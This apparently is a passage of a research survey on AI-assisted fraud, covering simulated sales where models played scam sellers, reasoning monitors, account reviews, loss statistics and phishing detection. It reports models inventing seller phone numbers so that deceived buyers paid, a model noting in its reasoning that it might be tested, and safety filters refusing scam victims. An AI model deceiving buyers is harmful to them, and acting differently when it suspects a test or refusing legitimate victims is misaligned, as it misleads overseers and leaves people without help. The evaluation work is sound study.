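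A model can protect the buyer without that fact, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. It usually continued the sale but let the buyer pay on delivery, which keeps a dishonest seller from getting any money and is only a small disadvantage to an honest one. This is close to a safe completion, but it doesn't count as a refusal. Measured only by refusals and warnings, Opus 5.5 (7 of 120) therefore looks hardly safer than GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (none), although its buyers lost money less than a third as often. This result may slightly overstate the safety of Opus 5.5, because its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 38 conversations.

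When suspicious buyers wanted proof of the seller's identity, several models made it up. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. As with the question about being an AI, the model had all the information it needed to avoid a false answer, since its instructions contained no phone number. A developer could train a model never to invent identifying details for someone who may rely on them, and this would hardly affect honest businesses.

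In 472 conversations, the seller described the situation as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, but the buyer still paid in 133 of them. A monitor that read the seller's reasoning might have stopped these 133 sales. They made up less than a fifth of all payments, partly because the researchers couldn't read GPT-6.1 Sol Pro's reasoning.

Models can also carry out scams by phone. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing obtained sensitive information from a substantial share of people. Squire cites work from 2024 in which voice agents completed common phone scams from start to finish. Such experiments mainly measure whether the attack works and what it costs. Much less is known about how people judge whether a voice is real.

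### What providers can see in an account

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it much easier to review a whole account than to judge single requests, and a simple calculation explains why. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and that certain signs, such as writing to customers of several different banks, are three times as common among fraudsters as among other users. If the signs are independent, $n$ of them change the odds to

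$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 3^{n}$$

In an invented example, the chance that an account belongs to a fraudster is 0.3% after one sign of fraud, 42% after six and 95% after nine. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but real signs rarely are, since an agency that writes e-mails for banks would show many of the same ones. An investigator can also wait for outside evidence, such as a victim's complaint that quotes a message from the account, but by then at least one person may have lost money.

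*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses advice from fraud specialists to break a crime into stages, then tests a model with a series of requests that follow them. A model may help with all the earlier requests before refusing the last one.

OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic described similar work that August, according to Heiding and Lermen. The reports show that some criminals use these models and that account reviews catch some of them. A count of networks doesn't show how many the provider missed, whether banned networks moved to another model, or how much the model contributed to the crime, because a network that used ChatGPT to correct its spelling counts the same as one that could not have operated without it.

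Workers in the compounds had strict orders to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government, according to interviews by Gressel and colleagues. Monitoring, or the fear of it, evidently influences criminals, but in this case it only made them choose an American model. Most of the 34 interviewees said that workers hid their location to use it.

### What the loss figures can show

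Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The average reported loss was around $33,000 across about 147,000 victims. Reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

These figures cover all fraud, whether or not criminals used AI. The increases began too early for language models to have caused all of them. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT only reached 100 million users in January 2023. Better reporting, more online shopping and the growth of the scam compounds could each account for part of the rise.

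Even a perfect record of which frauds involved AI would not show how much AI adds to fraud losses. If a scam worker uses ChatGPT to translate messages and a victim then loses $50,000, the whole sum counts as an "AI-related" loss. Without ChatGPT, the worker might have stolen the same amount using an older translation program, or might never have been able to write to that victim. Estimating the difference would require comparing similar operations with and without the model, as the phishing experiments do for clicks.

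Those experiments suggest that models mostly made phishing cheaper, and there is only weak evidence that they made it more persuasive than experts' work. The models' effect should therefore appear first in the number of personalised attacks, and in attacks on people whom criminals previously considered too poor or too difficult to target.

### Models that recognise scams

A model that checks incoming e-mail has an advantage over the model that wrote it because it can compare the claimed sender with the actual sending address. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing e-mails and 18 legitimate ones. It detected 97.25% of the phishing e-mails and flagged none of the legitimate ones, often citing the sender's address as a reason for suspicion.

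The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), presents this as a result for 381 e-mails with zero false positives. But the test included only 18 legitimate e-mails, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter useless for an ordinary inbox. The phishing e-mails were also rather uniform, because models wrote 301 of them from the same template. The category results imply that all ten misses were among the 53 scams from public databases, the kind people receive most often.

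In a smaller trial, five models did better when the researchers asked whether an e-mail was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. Asking about suspicion made Mistral's model more prone to false alarms, but it did not have this effect on Claude. Several models also gave sensible advice, such as checking with the supposed sender through another channel.

Heiding and Lermen doubt that detection by models will work in the long run. Criminals can use the same detectors to check their own messages before sending them, and instructions hidden in an e-mail can mislead the model that reads it. They would prefer a reliable way to prove who sent a message, along with identity checks for anyone who registers a web address, both of which would provide information about the sender that the text lacks.

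A correct warning helps only if the person acts on it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment designed to address this problem. People watched a simulated phone scam in five stages and answered questions after each. One group had no help from AI, while another saw a model's continuous predictions of what the caller would say next. This is a more realistic test than counting a model's correct labels, but the researchers told everyone beforehand that the call might be a scam, and real victims get no such warning.

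Programs can ignore warnings too. In Squire's test, Muse Spark often stepped out of its role as seller to warn the buyer. In 35 conversations, the copy of Muse Spark playing the buyer treated a warning as attempted manipulation. Developers train models to distrust unexpected instructions in text from strangers, and a sincere warning can resemble such an instruction. These errors will matter more as people let agents do their shopping.

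Safety training could also make a model less useful to victims. Someone who pastes in a threatening letter from the "tax office" and asks whether it is real sends the model much the same text as a fraudster who wants to improve it. A filter may block both, and a model that saw few warnings about fraud in training may answer the victim badly.

In Jordan's experiment, models almost always answered requests for explanations. But victims sometimes also need text they can send, such as a message to the bank that quotes the fraudster, or a reply that keeps the fraudster talking while the police trace a payment. To check that a model helps victims with this, a developer could pair each scam request in a safety test with a victim's request about the same scam, and count a refusal of the victim as a failure.
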